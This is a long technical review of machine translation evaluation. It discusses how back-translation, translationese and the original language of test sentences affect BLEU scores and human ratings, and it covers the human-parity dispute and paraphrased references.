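1. They trained translation systems from German to English and from English to German on human-translated pairs.
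2. They translated 216.5 million German news sentences into English and then back into German.
3. They trained a third model to turn each of these round-trip versions back into the original German sentence.

The round trip gives natural German some of the awkwardness of machine translation, and the post-editor learns to remove it. A translation system first translates an English text into German, and the post-editor then rewrites the German without access to the English. As in back-translation, the model learns to produce human-written text from machine-made input, so it is a useful second test of whether BLEU gives higher scores to more natural output.

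The post-editor can also correct some mistakes of meaning. For the headline "Obama receives Netanyahu", the translation system chose "erhält", a verb for receiving a parcel or a letter. The post-editor changed it to "empfängt", the verb for receiving a guest.

Crowd workers rated fluency from 1 to 5. In a separate question, they saw the source sentence and decided whether the translation contradicted it. The accuracy figures below are the percentage of judgements in which workers found no contradiction. Three workers judged each output, and all the results are for natural English input.

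| System | 2016: BLEU | Fluency | Accuracy | 2017: BLEU | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitext only | 38.2 | 4.49 | 94.4% | 31.6 | 4.52 | 94.6% |
| Bitext only, post-edited | 32.2 | 4.59 | 95.0% | 28.5 | 4.58 | 94.8% |
| Back-translation | 38.7 | 4.64 | 95.8% | 32.6 | 4.65 | 95.4% |
| Back-translation, post-edited | 32.9 | 4.63 | 96.2% | 29.2 | 4.68 | 96.4% |
| Human reference | – | 4.67 | 98.6% | – | 4.70 | 99.2% |

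Post-editing lowered the bitext-only system's BLEU score by six points on the 2016 test, but its fluency rating rose from 4.49 to 4.59. Accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.0%, which is too small a change to show that the translations became more accurate, but there is no sign of the damage that a six-point loss would normally suggest. On the German-original half of the same test, BLEU and the human ratings both improved, with BLEU rising from 29.9 to 35.7, fluency from 4.65 to 4.77 and accuracy from 95.6% to 98.4%.

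The paper describes the post-edited output as consistently more fluent and more accurate, which is a little too strong. The back-translation system already produced natural German, and post-editing its output hardly changed the fluency ratings on natural input, which fell by 0.01 in one year and rose by 0.03 in the other. BLEU still fell by 5.8 and 3.4 points.

In the same ratings, back-translation raised fluency over the bitext-only system by 0.15 and 0.13 in the two years on natural input, and by 0.14 and 0.05 on translated input. BLEU rose by 0.5 and 1.0 points on natural input, and by 7.7 and 5.8 on translated input. In this experiment, BLEU rose along with fluency on natural input, but the BLEU gains differed far more between natural and translated input than the fluency gains did.

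### Did accuracy improve too?

*BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) tested the same kinds of system on the 2019 English-to-German test, which contains only natural English input. Raters scored each translation from 0 to 100 for how adequately it expressed the meaning of the source.

| System | Adequacy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Bitext only | 84.5 | 39.4 |
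| Post-edited | 86.1 | 34.6 |
| Back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 |

The bitext-only system had the highest BLEU score and the lowest rating. Raters were asked how well the translations conveyed meaning, so the 3.3-point rating gain from back-translation suggests an improvement in that respect. Freitag and colleagues suspect that raters give higher ratings to translations that follow the source's word order because they are easier to rate. If so, the more natural systems may have a larger advantage than the ratings show.

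This fits the ratings for correctness and completeness that Edunov and colleagues collected, but not the French-to-English result, where adequacy on natural input did not improve. The rating instructions may explain part of the difference. Bogoychev and Sennrich told raters to ignore bad English when judging adequacy, as long as the meaning came across. Without such an instruction, raters may give a smoothly written translation a higher mark for meaning. The systems and languages also differed, so both results could be correct. The evidence for better fluency is more consistent. It comes from three research teams, and both studies that rated the halves separately found better fluency on natural input.

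### First with readers, sixth and eighth by BLEU

The same conflict appears in the public WMT competitions. In 2018, Bojar and colleagues reported that Facebook's English-to-German entry, an invited late submission built on large-scale back-translation, had the highest human rating, 0.653 against 0.561 for the next system. Edunov and colleagues reported that it ranked only sixth by BLEU on the whole test.

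In this case, the human ratings showed some of the same pattern as BLEU. Facebook's entry, which Zhang and Toral list anonymously as "online-Z", ranked first on both halves when they scored them separately. But its lead over the next system was 0.12 on translated input and only 0.04 on natural input, where it was not significantly ahead of every competitor. That could be because many competitors also used back-translation, or because the raters judged natural input against translated references.

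In 2019, human raters again ranked Facebook's English-to-German entry first, with a standardised score of 0.347, but it came eighth by BLEU. Freitag and colleagues list its BLEU score as 43.6, compared with 46.0 for a Microsoft Research Asia entry that the raters scored at 0.214. *Facebook FAIR's WMT19 News Translation Task Submission* (2019) reports that the team came first in all four translation directions it entered.

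These rankings are weaker evidence than the controlled comparisons. The 2019 entry also combined several models, fine-tuned them and reranked their candidate translations, so its ranking can't be credited to back-translation alone. The English-to-German win also depended on the organisers' adjustment for strict and generous raters. Before that adjustment, two Microsoft systems had higher averages, 93.0 and 92.6 against Facebook's 90.3.

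### What BLEU overstates and what it misses

A pooled BLEU score overstates the BLEU gain on natural input, but it may not overstate the improvement in quality. BLEU points and rating points have no common scale, so nobody can convert readers' preference for the back-translation systems into BLEU points.

Using only the natural half of the test removes the first problem but can create another, because BLEU on natural input can fail to reflect a gain that readers notice. A developer who saw the English-to-German system of Edunov and colleagues lose 1.4 points there might well have dropped back-translation, even though professional translators preferred the system that used it. In the French-to-English experiment, the pooled score would have led to a better choice than the score on natural input, because it ranked back-translation first and forward translation last, as the fluency raters did.

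But the pooled score reached that result because of its large gain on translated input, and it does not always favour the more fluent system. Post-editing the bitext-only system's output lowered the pooled score for 2016 from 35.0 to 33.6, even though raters found the post-edited output more fluent on both halves of the test.

Human ratings are also missing for the largest BLEU losses, the drops of up to 12.1 points that Marie and colleagues found on natural input. Their back-translations came from plain beam search, while the English-to-German and French-to-English systems that raters compared separately on each half of the test sets used sampling or added noise. Bogoychev and Sennrich's raters found no significant loss of meaning in a system that scored 1.3 BLEU points lower on average, but a loss of twelve points could well include many copied or mistranslated sentences. The rated systems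 were also trained on at least 5 million human-translated sentence pairs and translated between English and German, French or Russian. These studies have no ratings for languages with very little training data, where back-translation raised BLEU on natural input too, so they can't show how much of that gain readers would notice.

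## Does the gap come from the source, the reference or the training data?

The reference accounts for most of the gap, at least in the large systems researchers have tested directly. Back-translation's BLEU lead on target-original sentences shrank or disappeared when a translated reference replaced the natural one, even though the systems' output stayed the same. Translated input gave the back-translation systems only a small extra advantage. Topic and the translation direction of the training data also matter, but both are harder to separate from style.

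Researchers have offered four explanations for BLEU gains that fall mostly on the target-original half:

- Translated input resembles the machine-translated source sentences in back-translated training data, so the system finds it familiar.
- Back-translation teaches a system to write natural text, and only the target-original half has natural references that reward it.
- The halves cover different topics. Back-translated data usually comes from target-language newspapers, and so do the target-original test sentences.
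- A system does best on test sentences that people translated in the same direction as its training data, and back-translated pairs have the same layout as target-original ones.

The last explanation partly contains the other three, because sentence pairs translated in the same direction tend to share source style, target style and topics. Comparing the two halves of the test set changes all three at once, so the most informative experiments change only the source or only the reference.

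### Changing only the source

Edunov and colleagues tested this with double translations. They had each system translate both the natural source sentences (X) and X\*\*, which translators had produced by translating the references (Y\*) back into the source language. They then used BLEU to score both outputs against Y\*.

| Direction | Bitext only, X | Bitext only, X\*\* | Rise | With BT, X | With BT, X\*\* | Rise |
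|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 33.7 | 39.7 | +6.0 | 32.3 | 39.2 | +6.9 |
| German to English | 40.3 | 46.9 | +6.6 | 38.6 | 45.6 | +7.0 |
| English to Russian | 31.3 | 42.8 | +11.5 | 31.9 | 44.0 | +12.1 |
| Russian to English | 43.8 | 49.9 | +6.1 | 41.2 | 47.6 | +6.4 |

If familiar-looking input were the main cause, the back-translation systems should gain much more from X\*\* than the bitext-only systems. They gained only 0.3 to 0.9 points more, though they led the bitext-only systems by 5.7 to 10.1 points on the target-original half. Edunov and colleagues conclude that both kinds of system benefit equally. That is nearly right, but the back-translation system gained slightly more in all four directions, so familiar-looking input may have a small effect.

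The method partly explains the large rise for both systems. The translators wrote X\*\* from Y\*, so X\*\* follows the wording of the reference more closely than X did, and a fairly literal translation will recover more of that wording. This cannot explain the whole rise, because raters who never saw the reference also gave both systems higher marks on X\*\*.

Whether the input is itself a translation matters more for a system trained only on back-translations. *Bridging the Data Gap between Training and Inference* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studied unsupervised translation, in which a system has no human-translated pairs and trains on its own back-translations. It compared such systems with supervised ones, whose human-translated training data had been reduced so that both kinds scored about the same on the whole test. Averaged over six translation directions, one type of unsupervised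 system scored 33.5 and the supervised systems 33.6. But the unsupervised systems were 3.6 points ahead on target-original sentences, where the input is a translation, and 4.4 points behind on source-original ones, where the input is original text.

For German to English, He and colleagues then replaced the natural German input with Google Translate's German version of the English references. The unsupervised system's deficit fell from 6.3 points (22.5 against 28.8) to 2.8 (42.1 against 44.9). Changing the source narrowed the gap by 3.5 points, several times the effect Edunov and colleagues found.

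The training data and test input plausibly explain why the two results differ. When learning to translate into English, the unsupervised system had seen only machine-translated German as input, while the systems of Edunov and colleagues had millions of human-translated pairs. The new input in the unsupervised test was also machine-translated, so it matched that system's training data more closely than a human translation would have.

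### Changing only the reference

Edunov and colleagues also ran the opposite test. On the target-original half, they compared each system's translations of X\* with both the natural reference Y and Y\*\*, which translators had made from X\*.

| Direction | Bitext only, Y | With BT, Y | BT lead | Bitext only, Y\*\* | With BT, Y\*\* | BT lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 31.3 | 38.9 | +7.6 | 39.5 | 41.8 | +2.3 |
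| German to English | 43.0 | 48.7 | +5.7 | 63.6 | 61.2 | −2.4 |
| English to Russian | 40.5 | 50.6 | +10.1 | 49.5 | 50.4 | +0.9 |
| Russian to English | 31.8 | 40.3 | +8.5 | 44.4 | 38.7 | −5.7 |

The systems received the same input in both cases, so their output was the same too. For Russian to English, the back-translation system was 8.5 BLEU points ahead when scored against the natural reference, but 5.7 points behind when scored against the translated one. The topics and training data were also the same, so only the change of reference can have reversed the result.

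Across the four directions, the new reference reduced back-translation's lead by 5.3 to 14.2 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.9 points from changing the source. The lead also shrank under BERTScore, which compares words by their learned representations instead of counting exact matches between word sequences. For English to German, it fell from 0.025 with the natural reference to 0.008 with the translated one.

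The translated reference is also biased. It favours output that stays close to the source, just as the natural reference favours output that reads like original writing, and professional translators rated the back-translation systems higher on these sentences in all four directions. The German-to-English score of 63.6 is also strangely high. Edunov and colleagues do not explain it, but the person who wrote that reference may have followed the source very closely or even started from machine output. The lead also fell sharply in the other three directions, so the main result does not depend on this score.

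### What each system's output resembles

For this explanation to work, back-translation systems must actually write more natural text. Edunov and colleagues tested this with language models, which assign a probability to each word given the words before it. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of words and wᵢ is the i-th word. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about each word as if 50 words were equally likely. Lower perplexity means that the text is more like the model's training data.

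The researchers had the bitext-only system and the back-translation system translate the same 76 million sentences of English news into German. They trained a separate language model on each system's output and tested both models on German written by people.

| German test text | Model trained on bitext-only output | Model trained on BT output |
|---|---|---|
| Translated references (Y\*) | 37.2 | 36.8 |
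| Natural references (Y) | 82.2 | 57.4 |

The back-translation system's output was much closer to natural German than the other system's, with 30% lower perplexity, but the two were about equally close to translated German. This fits the BLEU results for the two halves, where the systems' scores differed with natural references but hardly differed with translated ones.

Edunov and colleagues also infer that both systems write more like translators than like German journalists, because both models had lower perplexity on Y\* than on Y. This inference is weaker because the models were trained on translated English news and Y\* is also translated English news, while Y comes from German newspapers and covers different stories. Both systems translated the same articles, so comparing them with each other avoids this problem.

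In a second test, Edunov and colleagues trained one language model per target language on general web text and used these models to score translations of natural input. The back-translation system's output had the lower perplexity in all four directions. The difference was about 4 points for English to German (48.6 against 52.6) and German to English (74.8 against 78.7), and about 11 for English to Russian (61.7 against 72.4) and Russian to English (57.6 against 68.6).

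The tagging experiment by Riley and colleagues used no back-translated data, and it supports the reference explanation. When they switched their English-to-French system between natural and translated-style output, BLEU rose on one half and fell on the other. Raters then judged the translations of natural English from the 2014 test. Natural-style output scored 41.5 BLEU, against 44.6 for translated-style output, but raters found it more fluent in 30.7% of comparisons and less fluent in 24.2%, with no preference in the rest. Its adequacy rating was slightly but not significantly higher, at 4.72 against 4.67 on a six-point scale. The natural style therefore lowered BLEU by about three points with no sign that the translations were worse.

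The method worked less well for English to German. Asking for natural German lowered BLEU by 7.7 points on the source-original half and raised it by only 0.4 on the target-original half. Riley and colleagues suspect that 5 million training pairs were too few to divide between two styles. They did not collect ratings for these outputs, so some of the drop in BLEU may reflect real mistakes.

### Different newspapers, different topics

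Newspapers in different languages cover different events. Bogoychev and Sennrich cite local elections in Quebec, which appear in the French-language articles of the WMT tests, while the English articles are mostly about American or international affairs. A system trained on back-translated English news learns the names and subjects of English news, which could help it with the target-original half regardless of style.

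To separate topic from style, Bogoychev and Sennrich trained one language model on English news and another on French news machine-translated into English. They tested both on several kinds of English text. They normalised perplexity per sentence, so their figures are not comparable with those above.

| English test text | Model trained on English news | Model trained on translated French news |
|---|---|---|
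| English news | 101.9 | 118.7 |
| English news, translated into French by people and back by machine | 98.0 | 99.7 |
| French news, translated by machine | 102.3 | 94.4 |
| French news, translated by people | 114.0 | 111.9 |

The round-trip text in the second row is important because it combines English topics with a translated style. The model trained on English news should predict it clearly better than the other model if only topic matters, and clearly worse if only style matters. The scores were almost equal, so Bogoychev and Sennrich conclude that both matter and roughly cancel out.

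Style may matter a little more than this near-tie suggests. The machine translations came from sampling, so they contained more errors than ordinary output, and those errors probably made the model trained on them worse in general. The French results also suggest this. A model trained on machine-translated English news was slightly worse than one trained on French news at predicting English news that people had translated into French (118.0 against 114.0), even though topic and style should both have favored the model trained on translations.

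Bogoychev and Sennrich also tested whether a translation system can identify the original language of its input. They trained a French-to-English system on back-translated and forward-translated pairs to begin each output with a label for the original language. The label was correct for 83% of the training sentences and 69% of the test sentences. In the test set, the system correctly labelled 89.4% of the sentences originally written in French, but only 49% of those that people had translated from English. The test sentences contained no machine translation, so the system did not rely only on machine errors. It must have used topics, or features that human and machine translations share, but the experiment does not show which.

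### How large are the topic differences?

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Source-Target Domain Mismatch Problem in Machine Translation*, put a number on the difference in topics. They take text first written in the target language (T) and human translations of text first written in the source language (S), so that all the documents are in one language. After reducing each document to a set of topic weights, they compute the average similarity within and between the two groups:

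score = (sim(S,T) + sim(T,S)) / (sim(S,S) + sim(T,T))

The score is 1 if the topics match perfectly and 0 if they have nothing in common. On the WMT news tests, German–English and Finnish–English scored 0.79, Russian–English 0.76 and Chinese–English 0.65. Shen and colleagues call the mismatch for the European languages relatively mild and say the Chinese score is lower because the Chinese articles contain more local news. On social media posts, Japanese–English scored 0.61 and Nepali–English 0.64.

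They also checked whether translationese was producing these scores. They trained a simple classifier to tell original English texts from versions translated out of English and back. It was right 58% of the time using word frequencies and 52% using only topics, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only topics, it could tell text first written in English from text translated from German 64% of the time. The scores therefore seem to measure mainly topics. But the classifier ignored word order, where translators often leave traces, so the result does not show that translationese has a small effect.

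Shen and colleagues then tested how a mismatch affects back-translation. They trained French-to-English systems on 20,000 human-translated pairs and 100,000 extra sentences in each language. The French test sentences came from the European Parliament. They varied the English-original data from parliamentary text to film subtitles while keeping the amount of data constant. As the share of subtitles grew, back-translation's gain over the bitext-only system shrank. With subtitles alone, forward translation did better, and back-translation needed about three times as much English text to match it.

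This is good evidence that a domain difference alone can weaken back-translation, since the experiment did not vary how people had translated the text. But parliamentary debates and film dialogue, which scored only 0.29 as a pair, differ far more than two newspapers do. An even mix of debates and dialogue scored 0.78, close to the German–English news tests, though the researchers extracted the topics separately in each case, so the scales may differ.

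Back-translation still helped in two real low-resource settings where every test sentence was natural input. It added 1.9 BLEU points in each, raising scores from 20.4 to 22.3 for Nepali to English and from 28.1 to 30.0 for English to Burmese. Forward translation added 1.7 points for Nepali to English and 3.8 for English to Burmese, and combining the two methods added 2.5 and 4.3. For English to Burmese, forward translation had an advantage in topic and also had far more data, with 5 million English sentences against 100,000 Burmese ones for back-translation.

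Topic also affects which words a system gets wrong. In *On the Language Coverage Bias for Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2021) sorted human-translated training pairs by their probable original language and trained a system on each half. For Chinese to English, the system trained on source-original pairs scored 27.8 BLEU, the one trained on target-original pairs scored 20.6, and one trained on all the pairs scored 27.5. Style could explain much of this difference, so six people also compared 500 pairs of outputs. They preferred the source-original system's output in 37% of cases and the target-original system's in 21%.

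The system trained on target-original pairs tended to leave out names. One Chinese sentence called the hairy crab the most famous "image spokesperson" of Bacheng. The system translated this as "It is one of the city's most well-known image spokesmen", which mentions neither the crab nor Bacheng.

Wang and colleagues also found that word frequencies in the two halves of the Chinese–English training data differed almost six times as much for content words, such as nouns and verbs, as for function words, such as "the" and "of". They take this as a sign that the halves differ more in topic than in style. However, they had sorted the sentence pairs by how closely each side resembled ordinary text in its own language. Sentences about local subjects are the easiest to sort this way, so the method probably exaggerates the difference in topic.

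Another result from Wang and colleagues is a reason for some caution about perplexity as a measure of natural writing. The source-original system's Chinese-to-English output had 20% higher perplexity than the target-original system's (31.0 against 25.9). When they replaced all content words with their parts of speech, the difference fell to 6% (14.2 against 13.4). A language model can therefore assign lower perplexity to a translation partly because it contains fewer unfamiliar names. This could explain some of the advantage that Edunov and colleagues measured with web-text models, although native speakers also found the back-translation systems' output more fluent.

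An unsupervised system can change the meaning of a sentence by shifting it toward topics common in the target language. The most frequent names in the back-translated German that He and colleagues examined included the USA, Obama and Great Britain, while natural German test sentences more often mentioned German parties such as the CDU and SPD. The system translated one sentence about Germany's coal-fired power plants and their share of the country's emissions as a sentence about plants and emissions in the U.S.

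### The direction of the training translations

Ni and colleagues varied the training data instead of the test set. Their CausalMT corpus of European Parliament speeches records each speaker's original language, so they could change the share of source-original pairs while keeping the amount of training data fixed. The table gives BLEU scores for German and English on the two halves of their parliamentary test set.

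| Source-original share of training pairs | German to English: source-original | Target-original | English to German: source-original | Target-original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.68 | 35.86 | 21.24 | 26.27 |
| 25% | 28.98 | 35.40 | 25.60 | 25.44 |
| 50% | 30.86 | 34.53 | 27.29 | 24.70 |
| 75% | 31.52 | 31.92 | 27.82 | 23.23 |
| 100% | 31.33 | 27.07 | 28.94 | 20.32 |

Which half of the test set gets the higher BLEU score depends on the training data. For German to English, the target-original half scored 11 points higher when all the training pairs were target-original, and 4 points lower when all of them were source-original. The same reversal occurred for German–French, English–French and Spanish–French. Target-original test sentences therefore do not always score higher, contrary to what earlier studies had suggested.

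The change from the 50% row to the 0% row also resembles the effect of back-translation. As target-original pairs replaced source-original ones, the German-to-English score rose by 1.3 points on the target-original half and fell by 6.2 on the source-original half. People did all the translating, so pairing natural targets with translated sources can produce this split without any machine-translated text.

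Topic could explain the switch, since German speakers in the parliament may discuss different matters from English speakers. In one of two tests of this explanation, Ni and colleagues ran the same systems on the 2014 news test, and the switch appeared again in all four directions between English and German or French. For German to English, the scores on the two halves of the test were 14.21 and 19.10 with target-original training data, and 16.02 and 12.91 with source-original data.

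They also paired each source-original training sentence with a target-original one of similar length and content, and dropped sentences without a match. For German to English, this left 107,000 pairs in each direction, and the switch remained.

| German-to-English training data | Source-original half | Target-original half |
|---|---|---|
| Matched, source-original | 31.70 | 28.68 |
| Matched, target-original | 26.35 | 35.92 |

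With matching for length and topic, training in the same direction as the test raised scores by 5.4 points on the source-original half and 7.2 on the target-original half, compared with 6.7 and 8.8 without matching. Length and topic seem to explain about a fifth of the effect, but the matching was loose, so closer matching might remove more of it. For example, one published pair matches "Let me make some comments on specific points" with "However, I have one or two points", which have a similar purpose but no real subject in common.

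### Back-translation and self-training on the same corpus

Ni and colleagues also compared back-translation with self-training, their version of forward translation. They split the corpus in two, trained on an equal mix of directions from one part, and used the other as extra monolingual text. The table gives the BLEU gains on the 2014 news test.

| Direction | Self-training: source-original | Target-original | Back-translation: source-original | Target-original |
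|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | +2.04 | +1.74 | +1.91 | +2.45 |
| French to English | +2.64 | +2.24 | +2.17 | +3.26 |
| English to German | +1.92 | +1.60 | +1.86 | +2.25 |
| German to English | +2.28 | +1.25 | +1.99 | +3.72 |

Each method helped more on the half of the test set where the natural text was on the same side as in its synthetic pairs. Self-training beat back-translation by only 0.06 to 0.47 points on natural input, while back-translation beat self-training by 0.65 to 2.47 points on translated input. Both methods helped on both halves, as expected for systems with so little training data.

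The results give little support for the paper's stronger conclusion, that back-translation can gain more on the source-original half when the synthetic pairs match that half. Back-translated pairs always have a natural target, so they match the target-original half. Back-translation gained more on that half in all four news comparisons and in nine of the ten parliamentary ones. The exception was French to German, where the gain was 0.2 points larger on the source-original half. Self-training was less consistent and did better on the source-original half in only six of the ten parliamentary comparisons.

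Averaged over both halves of the test, training pairs in the system's own direction (source-original pairs) are better for some systems and worse for others. With matched data, they were 3.1 points better for English to German and 1.9 points worse for German to English. In both cases, the better training set was made from English speeches. In three of the other four language pairs, one set of originals was also better in both directions. Some of the apparent effect of direction may therefore be a difference in the quality of the corpora.

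The systems were also trained on little data, about 90,000 to 250,000 pairs each, and every score comes from a single training run. Ni and colleagues assumed that members of the parliament mostly spoke their native language. Most importantly, they measured only BLEU. A system trained on source-original pairs learns to write translated-style text, which raises BLEU on the source-original half, so the scores could switch without an equal switch in quality.

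### How the causes combine

Training direction and the reference affect scores largely through the same process. Target-original pairs, whether from human translators or from back-translation, teach a system to produce natural text. When the reference is natural too, that text shares more word sequences with it and the score rises. When the reference is a translation, the same improvement raises BLEU little or not at all. The parliamentary experiments cannot separate this process from the effect of familiar input, because each training pair has both a translated source and a natural target. The double translations make it possible to measure the two effects separately, and for large systems the effect of the reference is much larger.

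Topic cannot be the main reason for the BLEU lead of those large systems. If they did better on target-original sentences only because their training data had more about the events, the lead should have survived a new reference with the same content. However, style and topic are not fully separate. A German newspaper has its own usual names for institutions and events, and a translator working from English may choose different ones. A system trained on millions of German news sentences will match the newspaper's names more often, which also raises its BLEU score.

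Reference style explains the results less fully for natural input. A translated reference that gives no credit for better style would account for a BLEU score that stays level, and one that favours literal translation could account for a loss of a few points, like the three points in the English-to-French ratings. Style alone seems less likely to have caused the losses of up to 12.1 points that Marie and colleagues found with untagged beam search output. Adding a tag recovered nearly all of the loss, but this doesn't isolate the cause, because a tag lets a system separate the two kinds of training pairs by source style, target style and topic at once. The untagged system may have handled natural input badly, produced a style that didn't match the references, or drifted towards the topics of target-language news. Human ratings and scores against a natural-style reference would help to distinguish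 these causes, but Marie and colleagues reported only BLEU with the standard references.

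## Which test sets and metrics avoid the distortion?

No single change to the test avoids the distortion completely. Using only naturally written source text prevents translated input from inflating the scores, but the references are then translations, so BLEU scores natural-sounding output too low. Paraphrased references and separate fluency scores corrected part of that bias in the few experiments that used them. The most dependable evidence comes from skilled raters who judge translations of naturally written text, ideally whole documents at a time.

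### The dispute over human parity

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their Chinese-to-English system had reached "human parity" on news, meaning that raters' scores for its output did not differ significantly from their scores for a professional translation. They tested it on the 2,001 sentences of the WMT 2017 test set, about half of which were first written in English. For that half, the system was turning Chinese translations of English articles back into English.

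*Attaining the Unattainable* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison on 503 of the sentences. Two professional translators and three bilingual researchers ranked three translations of each sentence, with the neighbouring sentences in view. TrueSkill converted the resulting 6,675 pairwise judgements into ratings, with higher ratings being better.

| Text first written in | Human translation | Microsoft | Google Translate |
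|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.94 | 1.20 | −3.14 |
| English | 0.77 | 1.06 | −1.83 |

The human translation was significantly better than Microsoft's system on text first written in Chinese. The system was slightly ahead on text first written in English, but not significantly. Since the raters and the method were the same for both kinds of text, they are unlikely to explain the difference. However, the text first written in English came from only eight articles, so a few unusual ones could have had a large effect.

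Toral and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings. Microsoft's system scored more than 6 points out of 100 higher on translated Chinese input than on natural Chinese, and Google Translate more than 10 points higher, while the human translation's score hardly changed. One likely reason is that translated Chinese is simpler. In samples of equal length, the natural Chinese had 13% more distinct words.

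Graham and colleagues found a more basic weakness in the original evaluation, which tested few distinct sentences. Microsoft had reported at least 1,827 ratings per system, but many were repeat ratings of the same sentences. Excluding the quality checks, about 1,630 ratings covered 181 distinct sentences, 92 first written in Chinese and 89 first written in English. On the Chinese-original sentences, the human translation scored 67.1 and Microsoft's best system scored 64.3. On the English-original sentences, the human translation scored 70.0 and the system scored 73.8.

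A small sample is a particular problem for a claim of equality, because a weak test can miss a real difference, which then looks like a tie. Graham and colleagues calculated that with 110 sentences, the usual significance test would detect a gap of the size seen here less than half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 385 sentences.

They therefore ran the evaluation again with about 900 distinct sentences, all first written in Chinese and shown in their original order. The human translation scored 80.3 and Microsoft's system 76.5, a significant difference. When raters scored whole documents instead, the human translation led by 78.9 to 76.0, but the difference was not significant with only about 110 documents. The parity claim therefore did not hold for text first written in Chinese, although this is weak evidence about today's systems.

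Translated input was one problem, and judging sentences in isolation was another. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) had professional translators compare the same two translations, using only text originally written in Chinese. When the translators judged the accuracy of isolated sentences, they preferred the machine in 49.5% of cases and the human in 41.4%, which was not a significant difference. When they read whole articles, they preferred the human in 52.0% of cases and the machine in 37.0%.

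Natural input makes a test more realistic, but raters still miss some errors unless they see the context. In an article about a Hong Kong festival, for example, Microsoft's system translated the festival's name as "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A rater who sees only the second sentence can't notice the inconsistency.

### Higher marks for translated input

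The parity dispute concerned one test set, but the inflation of human scores is widespread. Zhang and Toral found it for the best system in all 17 translation directions they examined. Graham and colleagues directly compared the two halves of each test for every system in the 2017 and 2018 competitions. On average, systems scored higher on the target-original half in all 16 directions, by between 1.65 points out of 100 (Russian to English) and 18.04 points (English to Latvian).

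Edunov and colleagues object that the two halves contain different articles, so one may be harder to translate. Graham and colleagues had already argued that the comparison was valid despite this possibility, because both halves consist of randomly selected news. That is a weak defence, because random selection within each country's newspapers doesn't make the newspapers' subjects equally difficult to translate.

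In their results, human raters scored systems higher on the target-original half of the test set both for German to English, by 7.7 points, and for English to German, by 6.5. The other seven language pairs showed the same pattern. Differences in difficulty alone cannot produce it, because both directions use the same sentence pairs, and reversing the direction swaps the halves. Articles from English newspapers, for example, are in the target-original half for German to English but the source-original half for English to German. If they were simply easier, systems would score higher on them in both directions. Differences in difficulty may still help to explain why the gap was only 3.2 points for Latvian to English but 18.0 for English to Latvian.

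Most of these raters compared the output with a reference, and the style of the reference also differs between the halves. The double translations that Edunov and colleagues collected avoid this problem because their raters compared the output with the source. Those raters also gave higher marks to output from translated input.

BLEU scores, by contrast, follow the pattern the objection predicts. For German to English, all 50 systems in the 2015 to 2018 competitions scored higher on the target-original half, by 10.0 points on average. For English to German, 62 of the 63 systems scored higher on the source-original half, and the average gap was 6.3 points. In both directions, the higher-scoring half was first written in English. Readers therefore can't compare a system's BLEU scores across halves, but they can still compare two systems on the same half.

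Inflated scores do less harm if they leave the ranking of systems unchanged, and rankings based on human ratings were fairly stable. Zhang and Toral compared the official rankings with rankings on natural input alone, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The lowest value was 0.303, for English to Finnish in 2018. It rose to 0.968 when they treated statistically tied systems as equal, so most of the changes were between systems that the raters could not reliably tell apart.

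Rankings by BLEU were less stable. Graham and colleagues correlated the systems' BLEU scores on the two halves in 48 competitions and found a correlation above 0.8 in 39 of them. For Turkish to English in 2018, the correlation was only 0.106, while human scores on the two halves correlated at 0.703. Only six systems took part in that competition, so one or two of them could account for much of the disagreement.

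Zhang and Toral also found that translated input raises scores more where machine translation is worse. The best English-to-Turkish system of 2017 scored 53.4 on the whole test and 13.4 points less on natural input. The best Russian-to-English system of 2018 scored 81.0 on the whole test and 0.1 points less on natural input. Today's better systems may therefore gain less from translated input, but these ratings end in 2018.

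### Source-original tests since 2019

The WMT organisers stopped using target-original sentences in 2019. *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2020) reports that an earlier version of its analysis prompted the decision. The old design had been attractive because it needed fewer translations, an advantage lost now that each translated sentence tests only one direction.

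The organisers also began to show raters the surrounding document. Läubli and colleagues recount that raters scored an English-to-Czech system significantly higher than the human translation in 2018, but significantly lower in 2019. Natural input may not fully explain this reversal, because the raters also had more context and the articles were new.

Researchers disagree about what to do with the target-original half. Graham and colleagues recommend leaving it out because people rarely need to translate a text back into the language it came from. Edunov and colleagues recommend scoring the two halves separately and relying on human ratings for the final decision.

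There is a strong case for leaving the target-original half of a test set out of human evaluation. Bilingual raters can judge a translation against the source, so they don't need a natural reference, and the translated input in that half only makes the task easier for the systems. For BLEU, there is a good reason to keep both halves, because only the target-original half has natural references. Without it, developers have no BLEU score that rewards natural writing. Scoring the halves separately would also have exposed the problem with back-translation years earlier, since the test files already recorded each article's original language.

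### Rewriting the references

A better test would have natural text on both sides, but Riley and colleagues point out that ordinary translation can't produce such pairs, because one side is always a translation. In 2020, Freitag and colleagues tried to approximate such a test using the 1,997-sentence English-to-German test from 2019. They kept the natural English and had linguists rewrite the German references.

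In a trial with 100 sentences, the linguists made few changes, and the scores changed little. The researchers then asked them to change the sentences as much as possible without altering the meaning. They told the linguists to note the key ideas, write a new version without looking at the old one, start from a different point and use synonyms. For example, one English headline said that the bells of St. Martin's had fallen silent as churches in Harlem struggled. The standard German reference also begins with the bells, but one paraphrase makes the churches' problems the subject and mentions the bells later.

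The researchers tested the new references on the 22 systems entered in the competition. The table gives Kendall's tau between each automatic metric and the official human ranking. TER counts the edits needed to turn an output into the reference, while YiSi-1, like BERTScore, compares learned representations of words.

| Metric | Standard reference | Paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.72 | 0.79 |
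| TER | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| BERTScore | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

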